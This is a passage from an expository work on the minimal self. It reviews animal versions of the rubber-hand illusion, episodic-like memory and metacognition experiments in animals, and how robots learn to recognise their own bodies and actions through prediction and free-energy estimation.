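An octopus that pulls back a pinched arm may be showing only a simple reflex, because the pinched skin sends a signal of its own. A rubber arm sends no signal, so an octopus that pulls back when someone pinches one must be relying on its eyes and in some way treating an attack on the object as a threat to itself. This mistake would show that the octopus works out the limits of its body from several senses, not just from the nerves in its skin, and that misleading evidence can shift those limits.

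The animal versions of the rubber-hand illusion are based on this reasoning. They test body ownership, the half of Gallagher's minimal self that the cursor and lever experiments don't test.

### What the illusion does to people

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published the standard procedure in 1998. According to *The Embodiment of Objects*, their participants rested the left arm on a table behind a screen and looked at a rubber hand lying in a natural position. An experimenter stroked the hidden hand and the rubber hand at the same time with two paintbrushes. Within about 30 seconds, most people feel the illusion, and the touch seems to come from the rubber hand. In the usual control condition, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of time, so what participants see no longer matches what they feel, and they generally don't report owning the rubber hand.

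Botvinick and Cohen measured the rubber-hand illusion with a questionnaire of nine statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. Participants also pointed to their left hand without looking, and *Over my fake body* reports that they typically pointed too far towards the rubber one. This error, called proprioceptive drift, shrinks or disappears if the strokes are out of sync or fall on different parts of the two hands, or if the hands are far apart.

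Later experimenters threatened the rubber hand. According to Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues, Armel and Ramachandran bent one of its fingers into a position that would normally be excruciating, which made participants sweat more. Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues found that a threat to the rubber hand activated brain areas related to anxiety about as much as a threat to the real one.

An animal can't fill in a questionnaire, but most animals will flinch from a threat or look at it without training. Drift can also be measured if the animal can learn to reach for a target with an arm it can't see. But psychologists accept these measures as signs of ownership because they tend to accompany people's reports of ownership, and drift is only weakly connected to those reports.

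*Augmentation-related brain plasticity* notes that drift and reported ownership often correlate poorly and seem to depend on different brain areas. In *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling of limb ownership*, Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2015) used a device to move the participant's hidden hand and found no causal link between where people felt their hand to be and whether they felt they owned the rubber one.

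The felt position of the hand and the feeling of owning the fake hand can change separately, because the brain can estimate where the hand is without deciding whether the fake one belongs to the body. The estimate can be a compromise between the felt position of the hidden hand and the seen position of the fake one, which shifts the felt position toward the fake hand. Some experiments have also found the opposite shift, in which the fake hand seemed closer to the real one than it was. A compromise between the two position signals would explain both shifts.

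### Monkeys reaching with a hidden arm

Solaiman Shokur and colleagues adapted the illusion for two macaques in 2013. As The Scientist's *Monkeys accept virtual arms as own* describes, a chair hid the monkeys' arms while a screen showed two virtual ones. The experimenters brushed the real arms and had a virtual ball touch the virtual ones, sometimes at the same time and sometimes not. After a period of matching touches, neurons in the areas of the cortex that handle touch and movement began to respond to the virtual ball alone, 50 to 70 milliseconds later than they responded to a real touch. We would expect this if the monkeys felt the virtual arms were their own, but the neurons might also respond this way if the monkeys had merely learned that the ball usually came with a touch.

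Liping Wang's laboratory in Shanghai measured drift instead. Fang, Li and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys and people a reaching task in *Statistical inference of body representation in the macaque brain*. Qi, Fang and colleagues (2022) then used the task with three monkeys while recording from 412 neurons in the premotor cortex and 238 in the parietal cortex, in *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit*.

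The experimenters hid the monkey's arm and showed the monkey a virtual arm that moved with the real one but was rotated from it by some angle. The monkey earned a reward for putting its hand on a target. If it relied only on vision, it would bring the virtual arm to the target and miss with its real arm by the full angle, while if it relied only on proprioception, it would not miss. The size of the miss therefore showed how far the virtual arm had shifted the monkey's estimate of its own arm's position.

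The monkeys' reaching errors grew with the angle between the seen arm and the felt arm, but levelled off or shrank beyond about 20 degrees. If the brain always averaged the two positions, the errors would have kept growing. Qi and colleagues explain the levelling off by causal inference. In their account, the brain first estimates how likely it is that the seen arm and the felt arm are the same, and the more likely this is, the more it combines the two signals. The estimate also depended on the previous trial. After a block of trials with conflicting signals, the monkeys' reaches with no visible arm were temporarily more scattered, as if they had become less sure of their proprioception.

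Training may have shaped the errors somewhat, since rewards depended on where the hand landed. A control with a wooden arm makes it less likely that the monkeys treated the virtual arm as just a cursor. *Representation of Bodily Self-Consciousness in the Macaque Brain* (Institute of Neuroscience, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019) reports that activity in the premotor cortex tracked the estimated probability that the seen and felt arms were the same, and that this probability was lower when the monkeys saw a wooden arm.

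In the 2019 experiment, the more people's reaches implied that the seen and felt arms were one, the more strongly they reported owning the seen arm. This link between drift and ownership makes the monkey results considerably more persuasive than drift alone would, although nobody can check that it holds in monkeys. The monkeys also controlled the virtual arm's movement, so the task may have engaged their sense of agency as well as ownership.

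### Rubber tails and a printed paw

The rubber-tail test doesn't require mice to learn to reach. In the experiment that Makoto Wada and colleagues published in 2016, a mouse sat in a steel tube while an experimenter brushed its tail and a rubber tail, then grasped the rubber one. The mice more often reacted as if their own tail had been grasped when the two tails had been brushed in synchrony. Buckmaster, Rathmann-Bloch and colleagues independently found the effect in both sexes (*Multisensory modulation of body ownership in mice*, 2020). As a control, they mimicked the stroking so that the mouse saw it but felt nothing.

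Wada, Shinoda and Uchino (2026) ran the latest version, reported in *Rubber tail illusion is not obvious in SH3 and multiple ankyrin repeat domains 3*. They compared 13 normal male mice with 12 that lacked *Shank3*, a gene linked to autism. A technician who didn't know the condition scored each reaction from 0 (none) to 1 (an immediate turn towards the rubber tail or retreat into the tube). In a separate test, the experimenter grasped the real tails of most of the same mice.

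| Average reaction | Rubber tail, strokes in time | Rubber tail, strokes out of time | Real tail, no stroking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mice | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Mice without *Shank3* | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

In the normal mice, the difference between 0.58 and 0.51 is statistically significant, with a standardised effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.76, but it is small in absolute terms. Most of the reaction occurred even when the strokes didn't match, and it was not far below the reaction to a grasp of the real tail.

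Mice may simply react when a hand grabs something nearby, or the control condition may also produce some of the illusion. *Timing disownership experiences in the rubber hand illusion* cites evidence that people can feel they own a well-aligned artificial hand just from looking at it. If the same is true of mice, the comparison underestimates the effect. The person who stroked and grasped must also have known whether the strokes matched, and the difference between conditions is small enough that a slightly firmer grasp in one could matter.

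The mice without *Shank3* showed no significant difference, but they also reacted less when someone grasped their real tails, so they may just be less responsive. An earlier paper by the same group, *Rubber tail illusion is weakened in Ca2+-dependent activator protein for secretion 2 (Caps2)-knockout mice*, avoids this problem. Mice without *Caps2* reacted less than normal mice after matching strokes, but about as much after mismatched ones and when someone grasped their real tails. They therefore seem to have trouble combining sight and touch. Similarly, the rubber-hand illusion tends to be weaker or slower to develop in people with autism.

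In *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, Hayatou, Wang and colleagues (2025) held ten mice still by the head, hid each mouse's right forepaw under a platform and put a painted, 3D-printed copy on top. Motors, rather than an experimenter, brushed the hidden paw and the copy for two minutes and then swung a white arrowhead to within a centimetre of the copy, while cameras tracked the mouse's eyes.

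At first the mice glanced towards the arrowhead whether or not the strokes had matched. About a second later, they looked towards it again, on average, if the strokes had matched, but their eyes returned to the resting position if they had not. When Hayatou and colleagues replaced the paw with a white block, the difference between matching and mismatched strokes was smaller but did not disappear. They tested the block 40 days after the paw, so the mice may also have grown used to the threat.

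Hayatou and colleagues had expected the mice's pupils to widen more after matching strokes, as a sign of alarm, but they widened less. A plausible explanation is that the mice were looking more directly at a bright object, which would make their pupils shrink. Even so, the gaze result lacks the clear sign of fear that would make it more like the human reaction.

Hayatou and colleagues also use their result to argue against some psychologists' view that people report owning the rubber hand because they expect to or because they are suggestible. Mice presumably have no such expectations, so the effect on their behaviour must have another cause. This is a good argument about reactions to a threat, but the sceptics are mainly trying to explain what people say they feel, and mice can't report feelings.

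### The octopus and the gel arm

The largest effect in any of these animals comes from an octopus experiment by Kawashima and Ikeda (*Rubber arm illusion in octopus*, 2025). They attached an arm made of soft gel to an opaque partition. They tested six plain-body octopuses, according to Kloosterman (*Octopus falls for the rubber arm trick*, 2025).

*Body ownership* (Cadete and Longo, 2025) describes how the experimenters placed the fake arm above one of the octopus's real arms, touched both at corresponding places, then pinched the fake arm with tweezers. In the three control conditions, the touches were out of sync, the touches were omitted, or the touches matched but the real arm was curved while the fake arm was straight.

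After matching touches on real and fake arms in the same posture, the octopuses pulled back their real arm in 79 per cent of trials, compared with no more than 10 per cent in any control condition. They also changed posture in 56 per cent of trials, changed colour in 47 per cent and fled in 25 per cent, and almost never did these things in the control conditions. The percentages are less precise than they look, because they come from many trials on only six animals. But the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it appeared in several kinds of behaviour.

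The result is surprising because octopus arms work very differently from ours. Each arm can organise its own movements and explores mostly by touch and taste, with little help from the eyes. The octopus brain also lacks the orderly map of the body found in the mammalian cortex. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a worm-like animal that lived about 600 million years ago, so Cadete and Longo think body ownership almost certainly evolved separately in the two lineages.

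### Could the flinch be a learned response?

The mismatched strokes serve as a control. In both conditions the animal sees the same fake limb, is touched, and faces the same threat, so a dislike of tweezers or the disturbance of being handled cannot explain why it reacts more after matching strokes.

Matching strokes also teach the animal to expect a touch on its own skin whenever it sees the brush touch the fake limb. After a minute or two, it might flinch at the sight of tweezers on the fake limb because it expects to feel them, even if it doesn't take the limb to be its own. Mismatched strokes break both this association and any illusion, so they can't show which one caused the flinch.

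The octopuses with curved arms provide the best evidence against this explanation. They saw the same fake arm and felt touches at the same moments, so they had the same chance to learn that one predicted the other. Yet they rarely flinched when the fake arm was attacked. Their sense of the real arm's posture evidently affected their response, as one would expect if they were judging whether the fake arm could be theirs.

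The mice provide weaker evidence. Wada and colleagues found no difference between the first and last four days of testing. A learned response might have grown stronger with practice, but it could also have formed within each session or early in the first four days. In the experiment with the printed paw, the block produced a smaller effect than the paw, which suggests that appearance matters as well as timing. The block's effect could come from a learned association, or from a weak illusion even though the block looks nothing like a paw.

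People also generally lose the illusion when a stick replaces the rubber hand, according to *Scrambled body differentiates body part ownership from the full body illusion*, or when the experimenter turns the hand by 90 degrees. But the rubber hand's posture doesn't always have to match the real hand's. Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025) touched the palm of a left rubber hand and the back of the participant's hidden right hand at the same time, and participants still felt that the rubber hand was theirs.

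None of Kawashima and Ikeda's three controls used an object that didn't look like an arm. They could strengthen their case by stroking a stick in time with the octopus's real arm and then pinching the stick. If the octopus pulled back as often as it did when the fake arm was pinched, learned association would be a better explanation than body ownership.

Even without learned association, a flinch need not show ownership. Matching touches may make an octopus feel that its arm is closer to the fake one than it is. Tweezers on the fake arm would then seem dangerously close to its own arm, which would be reason enough to pull back. The octopus would be wrong about where its arm was without mistaking the fake arm for its own. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson's work on people shows why this distinction matters. Neither the mouse nor the octopus experiments measured where the animals felt their limbs to be.

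## Tests of memory and confidence, and why they reach beyond a minimal self

Gallagher's minimal self is "unextended in time", so an animal could have one without remembering yesterday or knowing how reliable its memory is. Psychologists test animals for both abilities because they are closely tied to the self in people. You remember your last birthday as something that happened to you, and when you can't recall a name, you usually know you have forgotten it. An animal that did the same would have more than a minimal self, but it is hard to design a test that only such an animal could pass.

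### Anoetic, noetic and autonoetic awareness

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished three kinds of awareness and, as *What the functions of consciousness are* explains, paired each with a kind of memory:

- anoetic awareness is a tacit awareness of oneself and the world in the present moment, and goes with procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle;
- noetic awareness is explicit awareness of facts, and goes with semantic memory, such as knowing where you were born;
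- autonoetic awareness is explicit awareness of oneself as existing over time, and goes with episodic memory, such as remembering your first day at a new school.

A minimal self needs only anoetic consciousness. *The Emergence of Primary Anoetic Consciousness in Episodic Memory* (Vandekerckhove, Bulnes and Panksepp, 2014) describes this as a flow of feelings, bodily states and perceptions that amounts to a basic first-person "self-experience". Such self-experience is close to Zahavi's minimal self. Gallagher's senses of ownership and agency also concern only what is happening now.

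A creature has more than a minimal self if it knows facts about itself or is aware of itself in the past and future. In *Three Levels of Consciousness*, Wechsler (2019) places the mirror test at the noetic level. Children start to pass it around the time they begin to play pretend and to copy what someone else is doing with an object. He thinks all three abilities depend on holding a second representation in mind alongside what one perceives. In front of a mirror, this is a representation of oneself. He thinks children become aware of a self that continues through time later, at about age four.

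People with amnesia show that a self can survive the loss of episodic memory. Prescott and Camilleri (2019), in *The Synthetic Psychology of the Self*, describe Tulving's patient N.N., who after a traffic accident could neither recall past experiences nor retain new ones. He could still talk about himself and his preferences, but when someone asked what he might do tomorrow, his mind went blank, which he compared to "swimming in the middle of a lake". Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, report that some people with memory disorders even keep the feeling of being the same person over time.

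### Scrub jays and rotten worms

A chimpanzee named Panzee watched an experimenter hide objects in the woods outside her enclosure. Up to 16 hours later, she would get a person's attention, point, and guide them to the hiding place. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that Panzee knew where the object was but hadn't shown that she remembered seeing anyone hide it. You can know where your keys are, for example, without remembering putting them there.

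*Episodic memory in animals?* makes a similar point about rats, which can learn to press one lever for water and another for food. They have learned a rule about what is where, which doesn't require remembering any particular event. Researchers have therefore looked for animals that also remember when something happened.

Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1998. Scrub jays store food and dig it up later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Clayton and Dickinson taught one group of jays that worms were still good after 4 hours but rotten after 124. In the test, a jay stored one food in one side of a tray of sand, stored the other food in the other side 120 hours later, and searched the tray 4 hours after that. The worms were then either 4 or 124 hours old, depending on which food the jay had stored first. Clayton and Dickinson removed all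 the food and changed the sand before each search, so the jays couldn't see or smell what they had stored.

Five birds in this group stored both foods. Four of the five looked on the worm side first when the worms were 4 hours old, but all five looked on the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old. A second group had only ever found fresh worms, because the experimenters replaced the old ones. These birds went to the worm side first after both delays, so the first group had not just forgotten where the worms were.

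*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* sets out three criteria that Clayton and her colleagues proposed for episodic-like memory. The animal must recall what happened, where and when, combine these into a single representation, and be able to use the information in ways that were not fixed when the memory formed. Jays have done well on the last criterion. *Why might animals remember?* reports that if jays discover that a food has rotted at an unexpected rate, they change their predictions about other stores of the same food. They can also learn to look for worms after a long interval but not a short one, the reverse of the usual pattern.

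A small replication gave less clear results. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) gave jays four trays, two of which stayed covered until the search. They tested whether jays that avoid old worms go to the nuts or just look anywhere else, as they might if their memory had faded. Only four of 11 birds completed the experiment. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one went to the nut tray, one to the worm tray and two to trays they had never used, a result no better than chance.

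Worsfold and colleagues argue that fading memory can't explain their results, because over the first three minutes the extra searching after the long delay went to the nut tray rather than to unused trays. This is weak evidence because they tested only four birds, and the first searches look much as they would if the jays had partly forgotten. The 1998 comparison between birds that had and had not met rotten worms is still better evidence against the fading-memory explanation.

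### The cuttlefish's second meal

Cuttlefish don't store food, so Schnell, Clayton and colleagues used meals instead in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021). They tested six young adults and six animals near the end of their two-year lives. Nearly all the animals preferred live shrimp to pieces of prawn. The cuttlefish learned that prawn would be available again one hour after a first meal, but shrimp only after three hours.

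Each test day, the experimenters put two identical markers in new places in the tank, one for each food. The cuttlefish saw which food was where at the first meal and returned to the markers one or three hours later. The correct choice was the prawn marker after one hour and the shrimp marker after three. The experimenters added the food only after the cuttlefish had approached a marker, so it couldn't choose by sight or smell. Both age groups learned to choose correctly in at least eight of ten consecutive trials, and the old animals reached this level faster.

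Because the markers moved every day, the cuttlefish had to remember that day's first meal to know where each food was. The evidence that they remembered when they had eaten is weaker. A cuttlefish is probably hungrier after three hours than after one, so it could judge the delay by its hunger. It might also use the time of day if the first meal came at a regular hour. In another task in the same study, cuttlefish learned to visit different places for breakfast, lunch and dinner, and most went to the right place even when the experimenters skipped the earlier meals.

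### Remembering an event without remembering oneself

Clayton and Dickinson called what they had found "episodic-like" memory. Schnell and colleagues explain that the term applies when an animal remembers what happened, where and when, but has not been shown to be aware that the event is past or that the memory is its own. Tulving thought this awareness was essential to episodic memory. "Mental time travel requires a traveler," he wrote, in a passage that Wechsler quotes.

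In a later review, *Development of cognition in corvids* (2026), Miller, Claisse and colleagues, including Clayton, make the bolder claim that experiments have shown jays and other members of the crow family travelling through "their own subjective time". The caching experiments don't show this, because a jay could solve them with a record such as "worms, left side, five days ago". That record need not include who hid the food, just as a label on a box in a freezer can give the contents and date without the name of the person who put it there.

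The pattern of passes and failures is also odd if these tests measure a self extended in time. Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, found that the monkeys remembered what and where but not when. The chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* found food by learning which locations had been good before. Other results from great apes conflict. The test probably depends on skills that matter more to some species than to others, since it would be surprising if cuttlefish, which pass it, had a richer sense of their own past than chimpanzees.

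Even a simple program can produce some of the same behaviour. In *Episodic-Like Memory in a Simulation of Cuttlefish Behavior*, a simulated cuttlefish preferred shrimp while both foods were always available. When shrimp became available only in the third hour of each day, it chose crab after one-hour delays and shrimp after three-hour delays. Following a daily schedule would be enough to solve this version, so it is easier than the test with moving markers. Nothing in the simulated cuttlefish's choices suggests that it remembers having been there.

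Two other experiments come closer to testing memory of the animal's own part in an event. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, cuttlefish learned to choose one panel if they had just seen a crab and another if they had only smelt one. All of them still chose correctly after an hour, and most did after three. The correct choice depends on how the animal itself met the crab, but a memory of a sight differs from a memory of a smell, so a cuttlefish could choose correctly without remembering itself as the one who saw or smelt the crab.

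In an experiment by Thomas Zentall and colleagues, pigeons had to answer a question that *Thinking chickens* paraphrases as "Did you just peck or not?" This goes beyond most of the agency tests described earlier because the action is over by the time the bird answers. But the bird may need only a fresh trace of the movement to answer, without a sense that the movement belongs to its past.

A better test would check whether an animal remembers who did something. An experimenter could let a jay store some food itself and watch another jay store the rest, then train it to peck one key for its own stores and another for its companion's. If it pecked the correct keys for new stores days later, its memory would at least contain the difference between itself and others. Even this wouldn't establish autonoetic awareness, because, as *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out, referring to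 oneself and being aware of oneself in time are separate. People know many facts about their own lives without being able to relive the events.

### Monkeys and rats that decline a test

People can report only some of the memories that affect their behaviour. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, looked for a behaviour in monkeys that could serve in place of a report. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could take or decline a test that involved picking out that picture from four. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they were forced to take.

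The difference in accuracy between tests a monkey chooses to take and tests it is forced to take measures how closely its choice to decline tracks its memory. Suppose a monkey remembers half the pictures and guesses the rest. With four pictures to choose from, it guesses right a quarter of the time, so it scores 62.5 per cent on forced tests (50 per cent plus a quarter of the other 50). If it declines tests at random, it will also score 62.5 per cent on the tests it chooses, but if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will score 100 per cent.

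Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported a similar result for rats in 2007. The task was to classify a burst of noise as short or long, and bursts of medium length were the hardest. The rats declined the test most often after these bursts, and they were less accurate on difficult bursts when they could not decline.

The rats' behaviour has a simpler explanation. Noises of middling length had often led to no reward, while declining always led to a small one, so the rats may have learned to decline after middling noises, just as they learned the other two responses. This could also explain why they did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. A rat hears the same noise as slightly longer or shorter on different occasions. If it declines whenever a noise sounds middling, it avoids the trials on which it is likely to make a mistake, without needing to judge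 its own certainty.

This explanation works less well for Hampton's monkeys, who had to choose whether to take the memory test before its four pictures appeared and so couldn't react to a difficult set. On some trials Hampton showed them no picture to remember, and they declined the test more often. But a monkey might decline simply because the usual picture was missing, or because it had learned that tests after long delays usually go badly.

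Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, had six monkeys remember a location, then made the task harder in two new ways and easier in another. The monkeys declined the test more often when it was harder and less often when it was easier. A habit of declining after one particular cue would not carry over to new conditions like this, so the monkeys were probably using some signal of how strong their memory was.

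Monkeys also look for information when they lack it. In an experiment by Hampton and colleagues, monkeys were more likely to bend down and look into tubes when they hadn't seen which one held food. Hungry monkeys may just search until they see food, but this doesn't explain why monkeys decline some tests in other experiments.

### Whether confidence is about oneself

These monkeys use a signal about their own memory, but they don't have to represent that memory as their own. A monkey has direct access only to its own memory, so it doesn't need to mark it as "mine". Speech-recognition software can ask a caller to repeat a word when its best guess gets a low score, and few people would say that the software is thinking about itself. In the same way, a weak memory may lead a monkey to decline a test directly, without the monkey thinking about itself.

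Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states, doesn't require the highest of Tulving's three kinds of awareness. *What the functions of consciousness are* notes that the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and Lisa Son linked each kind to a different kind of metacognition. A rat that hesitates over a sound it has just heard may need only tacit awareness of the present. A monkey that checks a memory needs access to something no longer in front of it, but neither animal has to think of itself as the one who has forgotten.

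The zoologist Donald Griffin was more hopeful. In *Animals know more than we used to think*, he welcomed Hampton's experiment as a contribution to the scientific study of animals' mental experience. It may be one, since people are usually conscious of the memories they can report. But whether the monkeys consciously remember is a different question from whether they represent themselves as remembering.

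An experiment could make the self relevant by giving the monkey a partner. Suppose either of them can take the test, and the monkey has seen whether its partner had a clear view of the picture. If the monkey hands over the test when it has forgotten the picture but its partner should know, and keeps the test when the reverse is true, it must compare its own knowledge with its partner's. It would then have some use for distinguishing "I don't know" from "she doesn't know". The experimenter would have to introduce new partners and new obstacles to their view, because a monkey could learn a rule about any one of them.

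### Robots that recount their past

Engineers have built memories of events into robots. Prescott and Camilleri describe the Sheffield group's system for iCub, a humanoid robot developed by European researchers. The system compresses what the robot sees and hears into a small set of hidden variables. Each moment is a point in the space these variables define, and an event is a path through that space. Given part of a memory as a cue, the system can reconstruct the rest, such as a face or a voice. It can also generate "fantasy memories" from parts of the space that no real event has filled, which might help a robot imagine the future.

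A separate system by Peter Dominey and colleagues gives iCub an autobiographical memory. It stores a history of the robot's interactions and describes them using a learned grammar, so iCub can discuss past encounters with people in the first person. The word "I" is weak evidence of a self because the program only has to use it for events in which the robot took part. But the stored entries also record who was involved, which the scrub jays have not had to show they remember. A memory can therefore record that the rememberer was involved without anyone reliving the event.

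Prescott and Camilleri think that iCub's lower layers, which monitor its body and surroundings, meet many of the criteria for a minimal self. They don't count either memory system as part of that self, but they think stored events supply some elements of an extended self. In 2019 they hoped to join the two systems so that the robot's stories would draw on reconstructed scenes. Butz and colleagues still call it an important challenge to give a robot an episodic memory of its experiences. They expect such a memory to support a narrative self and an identity beyond the minimal one.

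## How a minimal self is built into a robot

Engineers usually give a factory robot a description of its body, including the length of each link and how each joint turns. The robot can then weld car doors without having to find out which object in front of a camera is its own arm. Engineers trying to build a functional minimal self leave out some or all of this description, so the robot has to learn the missing parts from its sensor readings as it moves.

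The robot then has to answer the two questions that Butz and colleagues pose, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" A common simplification combines them into one question, whether the robot is generating the signals it receives. To answer it, the robot has to learn how its motor commands affect its sensory input, predict the effect of the next command, and work out which nearby events its body has caused.

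This simplification causes a problem when somebody else lifts the robot's arm, as in the example of the doctor. A robot that recognised only what it moved as its own would not recognise the arm, so it also needs a way of recognising its body that doesn't depend on its commands.

### Curiosity, a body map and prediction

Robots already learn motor skills using exploration guided by curiosity, internal representations of the body, and processes that predict sensory input. Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020) argue in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* that these three mechanisms are also the foundation of an artificial self.

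A robot can learn only from movements it has made, so it has to explore. The simplest method is motor babbling, in which the robot sends its motors random commands and records what happens. This is slow for a robot with many joints, so some engineers use artificial curiosity, which steers the robot towards movements where its predictions are improving fastest. Such a robot would soon turn away from a television tuned to static, because its predictions wouldn't improve, whereas a robot that sought novelty could watch indefinitely because static is always new. In an experiment by Pontus Loviken and colleagues, a humanoid robot with artificial curiosity learned a set of postures, with its torso at different angles to the ground, in 30 minutes.

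The most important body representation here is the body schema, an unconscious record of where the parts of the body are and how they can move. It has to stay adjustable because bodies grow and wear out. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020) add in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* that a robot reaching for an object must also represent the space within its reach, to work out where the object lies relative to its body.

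Touch helps to mark where the body ends. The humanoid robot iCub has learned a map of its own surface from touches all over its pressure-sensitive skin, but few robots have a skin. Prescott and colleagues also point out that research on robots has largely neglected interoception, the sensing of processes inside the body. A robot doesn't breathe or digest, so it lacks many of the signals an animal uses to sense its own condition.

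### The comparator as an algorithm

Hafner and colleagues' third component, prediction, makes it possible to turn the comparator into a procedure that a robot can run:

1. **Babble.** The robot sends its motors varied commands and records each one with the sensory input that follows.
2. **Learn to predict.** From these records, a neural network learns to predict the next sensory input from the robot's current state and its command. Engineers call such a network a forward model.
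3. **Compare.** As the robot moves, it subtracts the predicted input from the actual input. What remains is the prediction error.
4. **Attribute.** If the error is below some threshold, the robot classes the input as its own doing, and if not, as the work of something outside.

The input can be sound instead of images. Antonio Pico and colleagues used the noise of a two-wheeled robot's own motors. They trained several forward models, each on a different pattern of motor commands, and the robot could identify the pattern behind a sound by finding the model with the smallest prediction error. They then trained one model while the robot babbled on a flat floor. When they put a ramp in the middle of the floor, the error rose as the robot drove over it, so the robot could detect a change in its surroundings from the sound of its own motors.

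Other robots use simpler or more detailed predictions. In 2004 Philipp Michel, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati had a robot learn the usual delay between sending a command to its arm and seeing the arm move, and treat motion that came after that delay as its own. Claas Lang and colleagues trained a forward model for the small humanoid Nao that predicts which pixels its arm will cover. The robot can then fade its arm out of the image, which makes an object behind the arm easier to detect.

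Hafner and colleagues suggest treating the match between predicted and actual sensations as a matter of degree. As a first approximation, the more accurately an agent predicts the effects of its own actions, the stronger its sense of agency and ownership. They hope to develop this into a measure that could compare one robot with another, or with itself at an earlier time. The combinations of movement and sensation that a robot can predict would form what they call a self-manifold. Its boundary would shift as the robot acquires skills, and its tolerance for error would vary with the situation.

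A small prediction error doesn't by itself show that the robot caused what it senses. A robot facing a blank wall can predict perfectly what its camera will register next, even though it didn't produce what the camera sees. The prediction has to depend on the command. One remedy would be to run the forward model twice, with the actual command and with no command, and to credit the robot with causing the input only if the actual command gives the better prediction.

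A large error can also be misleading. The robot on the ramp was still driving itself, although its motors sounded wrong. Butz and colleagues describe a "double comparator" that could help. Its lower level uses prediction errors to correct for disturbances. A second level monitors how well predictions and timing agree. It accumulates evidence about whether the body or the action is the robot's own, so a single error need not change the conclusion.

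### Estimating where the body is

A robot needs an estimate of where its body is before it can compare anything, but its senses may give conflicting information. Butz and colleagues treat making this estimate as a probability problem.

Let *x* be the true state of the body, such as the position of a hand, and let *o* be the observations from the joints, cameras and skin. The robot has access only to *o*. Ideally it would calculate *p*(*x* | *o*, *c*), the probability of each possible body state given the observations and a context *c*. The context consists of the robot's current assumptions, including what kind of body it has.

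That calculation is almost always too hard, so the robot uses a simpler distribution, *q*, built around an estimate, *z*. It adjusts *z* to bring *q* as close as possible to the ideal distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures the gap between the two and is zero when they are identical. But the robot can't measure this gap directly because it doesn't have the ideal distribution.

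It therefore minimises another quantity, the variational free energy, *F*. Free energy equals the gap plus a term that depends on the observations but not on *q*, so whatever adjustment lowers *F* also narrows the gap. Perception then consists in finding the *z* that makes *F* smallest. When states and observations change continuously, the robot can do this by applying a rule from the neuroscientist Karl Friston:

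d*z*/d*t* = −(∂*ε*/∂*z*)ᵀ Π *ε*

- d*z*/d*t* is how fast the estimate changes, and in which direction.
- *ε* is the prediction error, a list with one entry for each sense. Each entry is the observed input minus the input the robot would expect if its body were in state *z*.
- Π is the precision, the inverse of the variance. It gives reliable senses more weight than noisy ones.
- ∂*ε*/∂*z* is how much each error would change if the estimate moved slightly. The raised T means that this table of numbers is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.

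The minus sign moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the weighted errors. Butz and colleagues print the rule without the minus sign, which would be correct if the derivative were of the predicted input instead of the error.

An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose a robot's joint sensors put its hand at 0 centimetres, while its camera shows a hand at 15 centimetres. The felt position has a variance of 4 and the seen position a variance of 1, so their precisions are ¼ and 1. The rule becomes:

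d*z*/d*t* = ¼(0 − *z*) + 1(15 − *z*)

If the estimate starts at 0, the felt position exerts no pull and the seen position pulls it upwards. The estimate stops at 12 centimetres, where the two positions pull it in opposite directions with a strength of 3 each. Apart from terms that don't depend on *z*, free energy in this example is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision. It is 112.5 at the felt position, about 28.1 at the seen position and at its lowest, 22.5, at 12 centimetres.

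| Invented case | Variance of felt position | Variance of seen position | Estimated position of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision more reliable, as is typical of people | 4 | 1 | 12 cm |
| Joint sensing more reliable, as is typical of robots | 1 | 4 | 3 cm |

Swapping the variances moves the estimate to 3 centimetres, although both sensory readings stay the same. According to Butz and colleagues, people usually have fairly precise vision and noisy proprioception, while robots usually have the reverse. Other things being equal, a misleading picture of a hand should therefore shift a robot's estimate less than a person's.

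This rule always gives an estimate between the two signals, even when the result is implausible. If the camera showed a hand 150 centimetres away, the estimate in the first case would be 120 centimetres, which may be farther than the arm can reach. The macaques that reached with a hidden arm seemed to judge first whether the seen and felt arms were the same, and a robot needs to make a similar judgement before it combines the signals.

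Butz and colleagues treat the presumed body as part of the context, *c*. They call working out the context the hardest remaining problem and leave it for future work. Their equations therefore explain well how a robot could locate a hand it already takes to be its own, but less well how it would come to take the hand as its own, which is the harder part of the question "is this my body?"

The scheme addresses the question "did I do it?" by adding a model of change, *p*(*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*), which gives the probability of the next body state given the present state, the action *a* and the context *c*. This model supplies the predictions that a comparator needs. Butz and colleagues think that agency requires more, because people act on objects and bring about events. A robot might predict every movement of its arm but be unable to represent that it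 had knocked over a cup.

### A simulated infant under a mobile

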